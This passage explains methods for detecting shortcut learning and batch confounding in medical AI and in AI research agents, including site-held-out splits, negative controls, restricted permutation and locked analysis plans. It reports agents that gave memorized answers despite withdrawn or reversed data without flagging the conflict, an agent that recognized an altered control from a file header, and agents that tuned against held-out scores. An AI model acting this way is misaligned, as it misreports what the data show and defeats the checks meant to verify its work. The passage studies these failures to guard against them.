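Prediction accuracy changed little for features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as the main tissue types of breast cancer. It also changed little for BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer, which earlier models had predicted successfully in outside collections. This suggests that the stricter test can identify findings likely to hold up elsewhere, before anyone pays for an outside study.

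The individual figures are less certain than the overall pattern. Some of the mutations are rare, so their AUCs could have changed considerably by chance, which probably partly explains values as low as 0.404. Howard and colleagues also chose a one-sided test after seeing that performance mostly fell. That choice makes their p-values for the declines somewhat too low, but it doesn't affect the size of the declines themselves, such as the fall from 0.798 to 0.507.

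One hospital gave a more direct sign of a shortcut. The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer slides with a majority of patients of African ancestry. Models trained with the hospitals mixed were more likely to misclassify Chicago's patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry than models trained with the hospitals kept apart. There were only three such patients, so the result illustrates the problem but can't reliably measure its size.

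*Biased data, biased AI* later examined 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions in the same collection. Features from a network trained on images of everyday objects identified a slide's institution with 70% accuracy. Features from a network of the same design, trained to classify cancers in this collection, identified it with more than 86% accuracy.

### Keeping hospitals apart without unbalancing the test

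Assigning whole hospitals to groups at random can put most of the ill patients in one group. Howard and colleagues therefore had a program search for the most even assignment. For k groups, it minimizes

error = sum of (patients with this label in this group − total with this label / k)²

over all labels and groups, with every hospital in exactly one group. Suppose four hospitals have 100 patients each, of whom 40, 5, 30 and 15 are ill at A, B, C and D. With two groups, each should have 45 ill and 155 healthy patients.

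| Groups | Ill patients in each group | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A and B / C and D | 45 / 45 | 0 |
| A and D / B and C | 55 / 35 | 400 |
| A and C / B and D | 70 / 20 | 2,500 |

A model trained on sites A and B can still learn to recognize site A, but this no longer helps it when it is tested on sites C and D, because neither was in its training data.

The method found a perfect balance for 32 of the 58 features. For seven, all in colorectal cancer, at least one group was off by more than ten patients because fewer hospitals contributed slides. For one colorectal feature, a single group held more than three quarters of the patients because one organization supplied most of the cases with a known result.

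### Camelyon17-WILDS

Koh and colleagues also built Camelyon17-WILDS, a benchmark that tests how models handle differences between hospitals. It has about 450,000 image patches from 50 lymph node slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, and the task is to predict whether a patch contains tumor. Three hospitals supply the training data, and developers can use the fourth to choose between versions of a model. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth for the final test because its patches looked the most distinctive.

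In the original experiments, a standard network was 93.2% accurate on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The first figure is inflated because the new patches came from the same slides as the training patches. Accuracy at the fifth hospital also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. Three training methods intended to make models more robust did no better at that hospital, with accuracies of 59.5 to 68.4%.

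Half of the patches from every hospital contain tumor, so recognizing the hospital doesn't help the model predict the label. The model failed at the fifth hospital for another reason, probably the unfamiliar staining there. A drop in performance at a held-out site therefore suggests that something the model learned doesn't carry over, but it doesn't prove that the model used the hospital as a shortcut.

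Foundation models have since made this task much easier. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, trained simple classifiers on embeddings from eight models, using data from one of the five hospitals at a time, and tested them on each of the other four. The average AUC ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general image model, to 0.996 for Virchow2. These AUCs come from different splits and can't be compared directly with the earlier accuracies.

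Networks of the older type, trained from scratch, still do worse at new hospitals. One in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) scored 96.6% at the training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two. Finding tumor in a small patch is also one of the easier tasks in pathology. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) tested three pathology foundation models on whole slides, and their predictions of cancer subtype, mutations and survival all got worse when the data was split to reveal the institution's influence.

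### How many sites are enough

The fourth and fifth hospitals in Camelyon17-WILDS gave answers almost 15 percentage points apart. A team that had tested its model only at the fourth would have been much too optimistic, however many patches it used. If a model's true AUC varies between hospitals with standard deviation b, and sampling error at a hospital with n patients has variance w²/n, the average over S hospitals has a standard error of roughly

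√((b² + w²/n) / S)

With b = 0.06 and w² = 0.32, which are plausible values for an AUC:

| Hospitals | Patients at each | Total patients | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.022 |

Testing ten times as many patients at the same five hospitals reduces uncertainty less than spreading the original 1,000 over 20 hospitals. With only five hospitals, b is also poorly known, so a 95% interval has to extend 2.8 standard errors in each direction, or about 0.09 in the first row. The uncertainty is somewhat different in leave-one-site-out testing because the models share most of their training data. An agent that calculates a confidence interval from the number of patients alone will still usually make it far too narrow.

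### When a held-out site gives the wrong answer

A held-out site can share the confound, so testing on it exposes only shortcuts that differ between sites. Suppose that at every hospital, 80% of the ill patients but only 30% of the healthy ones have their X-rays taken with a portable machine. A model that recognizes only the machine has an AUC of 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.3)/2 = 0.75 at each hospital, so leaving out one hospital at a time doesn't reveal the shortcut. Chest tubes and patients' sex, which came up in the work of Zech's and DeGrave's teams, can cause the same problem.

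The opposite mistake is to blame an artifact when the new site's patients are harder to diagnose. Koh and colleagues point out that the usual comparison changes both whether the model has trained on data from the site and how hard the cases are. They instead keep the test patients the same and change the training data. When they moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the difficulty of the cases was not the main problem. In the cell experiment, replacing some of the training images with images from the test runs raised accuracy from 29.9% to 39.8%.

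Labels may also differ between sites. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for testing a model that grades prostate biopsies from several countries. Pathologists often disagree about these grades, so a model could appear to fail at a hospital whose pathologists grade differently. In the plan, one experienced pathologist regrades a sample of slides from every group of patients to give the researchers a common standard.

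A real biological link can also exist at only one site, perhaps because only that hospital treats a certain kind of patient. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that using separate hospitals for training and testing could hide such a link.

Under complete confounding, there is no useful site to hold out. If all the patients come from hospital A and all the controls from hospital B, leaving out A removes every patient from the training data and leaves no controls in the test set, so a classifier can't be trained and an AUC can't be computed. An agent in this position should report that the test can't be done rather than substitute a random split, which will run without an error message.

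### Repeated checks by an agent

A model's first score on a held-out site is an unbiased estimate of how well it works there. If an agent sees the score, revises the model and checks again, it begins to fit the model to that site, even though the site's data never enter the training set. Suppose the site has 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, and the agent tries 50 unrelated models that do no better than chance. The best of them will, on average, classify about 58% of the patients correctly. With 1,000 models, the figure is about 61%.

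People do this too, but an agent can make hundreds of revisions in an afternoon. The automated research systems that Luo's team examined already chose between candidates by their test scores.

Revising a model in response to earlier held-out results can inflate its held-out accuracy much more than picking the best of many models. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated 10,000 training samples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no model could truly be more than 50% accurate. The simulated analyst kept measurements that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and tested it on the same held-out data. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate.

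By luck, each measurement that passed the check was right on about 50.6% of the held-out samples, and combining 500 of them is enough to produce the 63% accuracy. Picking the best of a million unrelated useless classifiers would give an accuracy of only about 52.4% on a held-out set this large.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data (the holdout). The analyst can use the training data freely but can only send questions about the holdout, such as how often a certain model is right. For each question, the program does the following:

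1. It calculates the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 0.04, the program returns 71% for a model that is 71% accurate in training and 70% accurate on the holdout. If the holdout accuracy is 60%, the program returns about 60% and reduces the budget by one. It also adds noise to the threshold. Without noise, an analyst could make small changes to a model and use the exact answers to learn about individual samples in the holdout.

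In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. In a second simulation, 20 of the measurements were really related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

The mathematical guarantee is much harder to use. Under the formula that Dwork and colleagues prove, an analyst needs about 14 million held-out samples to ask 100 questions with a budget of ten and have every answer fall within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. Their simulations used looser settings than the proof requires. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) later derived confidence bounds for Thresholdout that depend on the size of the holdout and on how many questions had to use it.

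Thresholdout uses little of its budget when the training data and the holdout agree, as they usually do when both come from the same population. But a held-out hospital may differ from the training hospitals for real reasons, so even a model that hasn't overfit can use up the budget in a few questions. The guarantee also covers only the population that the holdout represents, so accurate answers about one hospital are not evidence about another.

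Another result from Dwork and colleagues supports the simpler precaution of revealing less about the holdout. If everything the analyst has learned from the holdout fits into k bits, the chance that the next analysis passes falsely rises at most 2ᵏ-fold. Ten pass-or-fail answers are ten bits, so the next analysis can keep its 5% error rate by requiring a p-value below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. An AUC reported to three decimals has about 1,000 possible values, so one AUC can reveal about as much as ten pass-or-fail answers.

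### One evaluation

The simplest rule is to evaluate once. A separate service holds the last site's data, which the agent cannot access. The agent submits its finished pipeline, and the service runs it and records the result. The agent can still revise the model afterwards, but that site then becomes a tuning site, and any new claim must be tested on another site that the agent has never queried.

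Mulliqi and colleagues planned their prostate study in much this way. They can check the model as often as they like on tuning data from other laboratories and scanners. Once it stops improving, they freeze the design, including any cutoffs, and only then open the validation data. They also sort the validation data by how independent it is of the development data. A fully external group comes from a laboratory and a scanner not in the development data, while a partly external group shares a scanner with the development data.

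This uses up sites quickly. A team with four hospitals can rotate through three of them during development and keep the fourth for the single evaluation. The result is then unaffected by the agent's search, but it comes from only one hospital, and performance can differ widely between hospitals, as with the 84.9% and 70.3% in Camelyon17-WILDS.

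## Negative controls for the data, the model and the agent

Held-out sites are scarce, and testing on them misses shortcuts that every hospital shares. A negative control needs no extra site. It is a test in which researchers already know the true effect is absent, so any effect they find reveals a fault in the data, the model or the agent.

### Blanks and impossible effects

The simplest negative control in a laboratory is a blank, a tube of clean water or buffer that goes through every step alongside the real samples. Bacterial DNA in a blank must have come from the reagents, the air or a neighboring tube. But a blank reveals only errors that can occur without a sample. In the disputed study of bacteria in tumors, most of the false counts came from human DNA that matched mislabeled genomes. A blank would not have revealed these because it contains no human DNA.

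Epidemiologists check for bias with negative controls, which test for effects that should be impossible. Lipsitch and colleagues popularized the idea in 2010, and *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice. A negative control outcome is one that the exposure can't cause, and a negative control exposure is one that can't cause the outcome. The analyst repeats the main analysis with the control in place of the real outcome or exposure. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) gives the example of a flu vaccination study that used hospital stays for injury as a negative control outcome. A flu vaccine doesn't prevent injuries, so if vaccinated people had fewer of them, they were probably healthier or more careful to begin with.

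The negative control also has to be subject to the same bias as the real comparison, which is harder to arrange. In the earlier protein example, the laboratory processed most of the patients' samples in spring and most of the controls' in autumn. It could have added the same amount of an artificial protein to every tube. If the readings for that protein were higher in the patients' samples, the disease couldn't be the reason. But if the technician added the protein just before the samples went into the instrument, its readings wouldn't reflect any damage that occurred while the blood stood on the bench.

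Researchers rarely explain why they expect a negative control to share the bias. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% of which gave a reason.

A failed control doesn't always discredit the main result. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that the false association may come from a problem that affects only the control, such as errors in how the hospital records injuries.

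### Calibrating a p-value with known nulls

With many controls, an analyst can measure how large the bias usually is and allow for it. In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) did this for drug safety. They repeated three published analyses as closely as they could in American health records. One tested whether the tuberculosis drug isoniazid causes liver injury, and two tested whether the antidepressant sertraline causes bleeding in the stomach or upper gut. They then ran the same analyses on dozens of other drugs that, according to product labels, a reference book and the literature, don't cause these problems.

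If the p-values were valid, about 5% of these harmless drugs should have had a p-value below 0.05. The actual share was between half and three quarters.

| Study design | Harmless drugs with p below 0.05 | Average bias, μ | Spread of the bias, σ | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isoniazid: users compared with other patients | 17 of 34 | −0.05 | 0.54 | 2 of 34 |
| Sertraline: past prescriptions of people with and without bleeding | 33 of 46 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 5 of 46 |
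| Sertraline: each person's time on and off the drug | 33 of 46 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 3 of 46 |

The bias is on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no effect. An ordinary test divides the estimate by its standard error, s. The calibrated test subtracts the average bias and adds the spread of the bias to the uncertainty:

z = (estimate − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

In the second design, people who took sertraline had 2.2 times the odds of bleeding, with a p-value below 0.001. But an average bias of 0.90 corresponds to 2.5 times the odds, so sertraline looked no worse than a typical harmless drug, and its calibrated p-value was 0.71. Isoniazid users had four times the odds of liver injury. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39 and the standard error was about 0.20, so z = (1.39 + 0.05) / √(0.54² + 0.20²), or about 2.5. This finding remained statistically significant after calibration, with a p-value of 0.01.

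The isoniazid design had almost no bias on average, but half of its negative controls failed. Some harmless drugs looked dangerous and others looked protective. An analyst who looked only at the average would have concluded that the design was sound.

Calibration greatly reduces power because σ doesn't shrink as the study grows. With the sertraline design based on past prescriptions, even an infinitely large study would need an odds ratio of about 4.9 before its result counted as evidence of harm.

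The same calculation works for batch effects. Suppose that in the protein study, the false differences among proteins known to be unrelated to the disease average zero, with a spread of 0.6 standard deviations. Calibration then raises the p-value of a protein with a difference of 0.6 from about 0.0001 to about 0.33. A real difference of that size would also no longer be significant. If the laboratory recorded the season, adjusting for it works much better, because the adjustment removes the bias and multiplies the variance by only about 1.6. Calibration is most useful when nobody knows where the bias comes from.

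Negative controls work only if they are typical of the comparison that matters. Schuemie and colleagues warn against using a random variable, such as the last digit of someone's zip code, as a negative control when studying the effects of diet. Such a control would pass every time because nothing biases it. Other foods are better controls, since the people who eat them also differ in income, age and habits.

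In *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis*, 91 to 96% of the 95% confidence intervals for known-null outcomes included the value for no effect, depending on the data source, which is a good result. A single control that shows no effect is much weaker evidence, because a small study can miss a bias and two biases can cancel out. With 20 people per group, an ordinary test would miss a bias of half a standard deviation about 65% of the time. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result. One sensible rule is to require the whole confidence interval to lie within a range of effects too small to matter, which a small study can't satisfy by being imprecise.

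### Predicting the batch, and predicting from the batch

A model can use the batch as a shortcut only if the features reveal the batch and the batch predicts the label. Two quick checks show whether both conditions hold.

For the first check, the analyst trains a classifier to predict the batch from the features. Medical image datasets nearly always fail this check. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes networks that identified the source of a chest X-ray with about 99% accuracy, even after black patches covered the areas where machines leave marks. When the researchers replaced each X-ray with a map of its anatomical structures, accuracy was still 87%, though some of that may reflect real differences between the patients. As in the pneumonia study, failing the check shows only that information about the batch is available. A dataset that passes may still contain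 that information, because the classifier may have missed it.

For the second check, the analyst ignores the features and ranks patients by the disease rate in their batch. The resulting AUC is what a model could achieve from batch membership alone, without any biology. In the protein study it is 0.8, so a blood test with a pooled AUC of 0.82 would be unimpressive.

An agent could easily get this second check wrong if the batches are small. Suppose a laboratory randomly assigns 100 patients and 100 controls to 100 batches of two. Batch and disease are unrelated, but ranking people by the disease rate in their batch gives an AUC of about 0.875, because each person's own diagnosis supplies half the data for that rate. To avoid this, the analyst has to calculate the rates from some of the people in each batch and test them on the others, which is impossible when a batch holds only one person.

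Neither check can find a batch that nobody recorded.

### X-rays with the lungs removed

A model that detects lung disease shouldn't work on images without lungs. Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021), in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, tested this on COVIDx, a public collection in which the COVID-19 images came from a different source than the others. They used one network to outline the lungs and made four altered copies of the collection. They trained five other kinds of network on each version to classify the images as normal, COVID-19 or other pneumonia. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, one of the five.

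| Version of the X-ray | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.933 |
| Lungs only, cut out along their outline | 0.917 |
| Lungs only, in a rectangular frame | 0.920 |
| Lungs removed along their outline | 0.927 |
| Lungs removed with a rectangular box | 0.897 |

These figures are averages over the three classes, so guessing would give 0.33. Removing the lungs along their outline lowered the score by less than one percentage point. That version still contains a lung-shaped hole, which might itself reveal the disease, so the rectangular box is a stricter test. Even with the box, the least accurate of the five networks scored 0.817.

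The networks must have learned to predict the label from something outside the lungs. They most likely used signs of where the image came from, but other parts of an X-ray can also contain medical information, such as tubes and electrodes on a very ill patient. A network trained on full images might rely on different features from one trained on images without the lungs, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the original models used the area outside them.

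Sadre and colleagues also made heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer. On images with lungs, the heatmaps usually highlighted the lungs. On images without lungs, they highlighted areas such as the stomach and arms, but the networks were almost as accurate as on images with lungs. A heatmap centered on the right organ is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to recognize the disease.

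Researchers can run the same test on other images by using a patch of empty background. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a network that identified people in a set of face photographs from blank squares of 20 by 20 pixels. Its accuracy was 88%, compared with less than 4% by chance.

A model that fails when the organ is removed from the image may still have learned a shortcut. A scanner's contrast, sharpness and noise affect the lungs as much as the background, so the organ itself can contain cues to which scanner was used.

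### Shuffling labels within each hospital

Analysts often test a model by randomly shuffling the diagnoses used as labels, training the model again, and repeating this many times. If the model does much better with the real labels than with shuffled ones, they conclude that it has learned something.

A model that passes an ordinary shuffling test may have learned only which hospital each patient came from. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with the site as well as with the features. In the example with 100 patients at each of two hospitals, where 40% and 5% were ill, a model that used only the hospital had an AUC of 0.75. After ordinary shuffling, both hospitals have about the same share of ill patients, so the model's AUC drops to about 0.5. Practically none of 10,000 shuffles would reach 0.75, and the analyst would report a highly significant result even though the model uses no signs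 of the disease.

Restricted permutation shuffles the labels only within each hospital. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, gives the procedure:

1. Split the data into a training set and a test set.
2. In each set, shuffle the labels among the patients of each hospital separately.
3. Train the model on the shuffled training labels and calculate its AUC on the shuffled test labels.
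4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that do at least as well as the real labels.

Shuffling the labels within each hospital still leaves 40 ill patients in hospital A and five in hospital B. A model that predicts from the hospital alone therefore keeps the same AUC as with the real labels, near 0.75, which is how the test detects it.

| The model's only input | Real labels | Shuffled freely | Shuffled within each hospital |
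|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A perfect marker of the disease | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The last number in the table illustrates an objection in *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019). The perfect marker contains no trace of the scanner or the staff, yet its shuffled AUC is above 0.5. Ill patients are more common at hospital A, so the marker is too, and the shuffled "ill" labels still go to truly ill patients more often than chance. A shuffled AUC above 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a model uses information about the hospital. The gap between the real and shuffled results is more informative, and here it is large.

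Chaibub Neto simulated both situations. With strong confounding and a real disease signal, the shuffled AUCs were close to 0.9, but the unshuffled AUC was about 0.98 and the p-value was below 0.0001. With somewhat weaker confounding and no disease signal, the unshuffled AUC was about 0.75, which looks respectable, but the p-value was 0.59.

Under complete confounding, shuffling labels within a hospital changes nothing because everyone there has the same label. Every shuffle gives the same AUC as the real data, so the p-value is 1 and no model can pass. Small batches also limit the test. Five batches with one patient and one control each allow only 32 arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than about 0.03.

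A pass accounts only for differences between the groups within which the analyst shuffled. If the groups are hospitals, the model could still be using differences in scanner or year within a hospital. For a continuous confounder such as age, the analyst has to divide people into bands, and bands that are too wide hide some of the confounding.

When each person supplies many records, a model may learn to recognize the person instead of the disease. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) describes a test for this, in which the analyst shuffles diagnoses between people but gives all of one person's records the same new label. If the model still beats chance when each person's records are split between training and test data, it is recognizing individuals.

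### Removing or reversing an agent's evidence

A research agent can also get the right answer by remembering it instead of working it out from the data. In October 2026, Zhang and Li tested for this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* by changing the data but not the question.

They used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published single-cell studies. One asks which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, a well-known marker. For each question, Zhang and Li made three altered versions of the data:

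- In the neutral version, they reordered the cells and genes and renamed the donors. The answer should stay the same.
- In the withdrawn version, they removed the evidence, here by deleting PECAM1. The data no longer support any answer.
- In the reversed version, they made the data support another option, here by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell. The answer should become PAX7.

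The researchers chose a statistic for each question in advance and used it to confirm that every edit had worked. The agents had no internet access and received the same instructions with every version. Most agents ran each version three times, but Biomni ran each once.

Evidence-grounded accuracy counts a correct answer only if the agent also responded properly when the evidence changed. When the evidence was withdrawn, the agent had to change its answer or say that the data couldn't settle the question, and when the evidence was reversed, it had to give the newly supported answer.

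| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

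The three Claude models in Claude Code averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% with only the question and some background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. The neutral edits changed their answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, so the edits themselves weren't confusing the agents.

When the evidence was missing, the Claude models said in only 35% of runs that the question couldn't be answered from the data, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 wasn't in the file and still chose it as "the only option left". The questions required a choice, which partly excuses this. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the credit agents earned for the original answer fell by more than half, and accuracy on the intact data didn't change.

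It is less clear that an agent should always follow reversed data. PAX7 is a marker of muscle stem cells, and a biologist who found it in blood vessels would suspect a labeling error. But the biologist would also mention that suspicion, and in most runs where the agent kept the original answer, it didn't mention any conflict. Agents were only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in cell-type proportions (67%, compared with 61% overall).

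To test whether memory was the cause, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten of the questions with a meaningless code. The results are for the Claude models.

| Ten questions about genes | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Hiding the names barely changed accuracy on the intact data, so the agents could do the analysis. When the names were visible, the agents' prior knowledge often outweighed the data. Hiding the names also removes other clues about the biology, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole effect, though it probably explains most of it.

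An agent's prior knowledge might protect it from a batch artifact that contradicts the textbooks, but not from one that fits them. An agent's report that it has recovered a well-known marker is also weak evidence that the data are sound, because the agent might have reported the marker without the data.

Automated grading initially missed the problem. Zhang and Li gave a language model the official answer and had it grade the runs. It usually scored runs that ignored the reversed data higher than runs that followed it (the AUC for ranking runs that followed the data higher was 0.12). When they told the model that matching the official answer wasn't enough, the AUC rose to 0.83.

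Eighteen questions are a small sample, and none of the edits involved a batch effect. A laboratory can build a control that includes one by using restricted permutation. The laboratory shuffles the diagnoses within each batch, gives the table to the agent, and asks what distinguishes patients from controls. Shuffling this way preserves the batch effect and its correlation with diagnosis, but removes any real effect of the disease within a batch. An agent that reports a biomarker has either mistaken the batch for the disease or searched until it found a chance result. Pure noise, like the random data that Kucharski gave to Claude Code, can reveal only the second error because it contains no batch effect.

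### Agents that try to refute a hypothesis

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system in which agents look for tests that a hypothesis could fail. Given a hypothesis such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", one agent proposes something that should be true if the gene has no such role, for example that its activity is unrelated to that of other genes in the same pathway. This agent is given the column names but not the data, so it can't choose a test based on its result. A language model then checks that the test is relevant, and a second agent runs it and reports a p-value.

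POPPER may run several tests and stop when it has enough evidence, which would normally produce too many false positives. To prevent this, it converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. The published example fits the formula

e = 0.5 / √p

POPPER multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10. When there is no effect, the chance that the product ever gets that high is at most one in ten, however many tests POPPER runs. For ZAP70, the first test had a p-value of 1, which gives an e-value of 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which gives 5.3 and a product of 2.7. The third couldn't be completed, and the final total implies that it counted as another 0.5. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047, which gives 23 and brings the product to 31, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

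Huang and colleagues measured false positives on null data, which they made by randomly shuffling the columns of real tables. The target was 10%.

| False positives on null data | Hypotheses from six fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

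It also accepted 58 to 64% of the hypotheses the researchers counted as true. Nine computational biologists had similar results on the interleukin-2 questions and took almost ten times as long, but the group was too small to rule out a real difference in results.

The error control depends on the language model as well as the mathematics. These results came from Claude Sonnet 3.5. With the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, the false positive rate on the interleukin-2 questions was 78%. Among the POPPER failures the researchers examined, the most common cause was an agent misreading a p-value (36%).

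The mathematics also assumes that if the main hypothesis is false, the null hypothesis of each individual test is true. Confounding violates this assumption. In the protein study, POPPER might test whether a protein has the same average in patients and controls, as it should if it is unrelated to the disease. The averages differ because of the seasons, with a p-value of about 0.0001. This gives an e-value of 50, so POPPER would accept the artifact as real after a single test.

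The null data couldn't have revealed this weakness, because shuffling the columns breaks the link between diagnosis and batch along with every other link. Ordinary label shuffling has the same problem. The 10% error rate is good evidence that POPPER controls chance findings, but it doesn't apply to batch effects. Shuffling the diagnoses within batches would test for batch effects.

### Agents that recognize a control

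A control is of little use if the agent can tell it is a control. While Zhang and Li were developing their test, an agent discovered that they had swapped two items by finding the original file name in the header of a compressed file. Some data files also contained summaries calculated by the original researchers, which would have shown the unedited evidence. Zhang and Li therefore removed the summaries and passed every file, including the unedited ones, through the same program.

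An agent may also recognize a negative control from the contents of the table. Shuffling every column separately destroys the correlations between genes, and an agent that plots them would see that something is wrong. Shuffling only the diagnoses leaves the measurements intact, but other columns may then contradict the new diagnoses, for instance if someone labeled healthy is listed as taking insulin. The laboratory has to move such columns together with the diagnoses or leave them out.

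Establishing that an agent is reliable also takes many controls. If an agent correctly reports no finding in 20 independent null data sets, its true rate of false findings could still be as high as 17%. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 72 null data sets with no false findings. An agent that always reports "no finding" would pass all 72, so the laboratory should also include data sets to which it has added a real difference.

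## Preregistered and locked analysis plans

An agent can run every negative control correctly and still mislead its user by choosing which analysis to report after seeing the results. Preregistration limits that choice because the researcher or the agent records the hypothesis and analysis plan before seeing the data that will test them, and readers can compare the report with the record. When there is no real effect, running one preregistered test instead of 20 independent tests lowers the chance of a false positive from 64% to 5%.

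### A confounded plan gives a confounded answer

The 5% covers only chance findings. In the earlier protein example, 80% of the patients' samples but only 20% of the controls' were from spring. Suppose an agent registers a t-test on one of the affected proteins before anyone opens the data, then runs exactly that test. The false difference is still 0.6 standard deviations, and the p-value is still about 0.0001. Registration even makes the result more persuasive, because a reader can confirm that nobody searched for it.

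*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built 42 test cases like this from brain scans. In each case, the mix of sites differed between the groups, and the plan, fixed in advance, left site out of the model. The paper tested four existing methods for deciding whether to report a finding, two of which used language models. All four accepted between 79 and 100% of the confounded cases, even though the language models had been shown how strongly site was associated with group.

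CONFIRM uses fixed code to decide whether to accept a claim, and it rejected all 42 cases. The code checks whether any recorded site, scanner, magnet strength or software version is associated with the group but missing from the model. The perfect score isn't surprising, because the same team designed the check and the cases. On 46 claims that earlier literature supported or contradicted, the strictest version of CONFIRM did about as well as an ordinary significance test. It accepted 48% of the supported claims and 13% of the contradicted ones, while the significance test accepted 52% and 13%.

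*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out that following a plan strictly can also lock researchers into a faulty analysis. A useful plan therefore has to name the batch variables, the test of estimability, the controls and the results that would stop the analysis.

### An example plan

Suppose a study measures protein P in patients and controls at four hospitals. The table shows a plan for an agent, whose software would read it as labeled fields in a file.

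| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Protein P is higher in patients than in controls |
| Contrast | Average log level of P, patients minus controls, at hospitals A, B and C |
| Exclusions | Samples above a fixed level of free hemoglobin, a sign of burst blood cells |
| Model | Linear regression on diagnosis, age, sex and the batch terms |
| Batch terms | Hospital, season, plate |
| Estimability test | The diagnosis effect is estimable with all batch terms included, and adjusting for them multiplies its variance by no more than 4 |
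| Negative control | An artificial protein added to every tube on arrival; the 95% interval for its adjusted difference lies within ±0.1 |
| Number of tests | One, with a threshold of p < 0.05 |
| Stopping rule | If the estimability test or the control fails, report the failure and do not estimate the difference in P |
| Held-out site | Hospital D, opened once, after the result from A, B and C is final |
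| Permitted deviations | Drop a plate that the laboratory rejects without seeing the results, then repeat both checks; label any other change exploratory |

The estimability test needs only the list of samples with their diagnoses and batches, so the agent can run it before anyone releases the measurements. When season is the only batch variable, adjusting for it multiplies the variance by about 1.6 in the design with 80 patients and 20 controls in spring, so that design passes. With 95 patients and 5 controls, the factor is 5.3 and the design fails. The limit of 4 is a judgment, and it means accepting a study that is only as precise as a balanced study a quarter of its size.

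Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, describe a system for brain imaging that seals a similar plan before the analysis. One of its checks is that the design matrix, the table of numbers that represents groups and batches in the regression, has full rank, meaning that no column can be calculated exactly from the others. Complete confounding fails this check, but the 95-and-5 design passes, so the example plan also limits the variance.

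CONFIRM sensibly limits how an agent can revise a plan after a failed check. The agent may add a measured confounder, but it can't remove one or change the question, the expected direction, the data sets or the thresholds. Every revision also counts as another test. In one case, the claim was that healthy older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The laboratory had processed the scans with four versions of a program, and the version was associated with age but missing from the plan. Two revisions that included the version passed every check on both the original and held-out data.

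### Time stamps and release of the data

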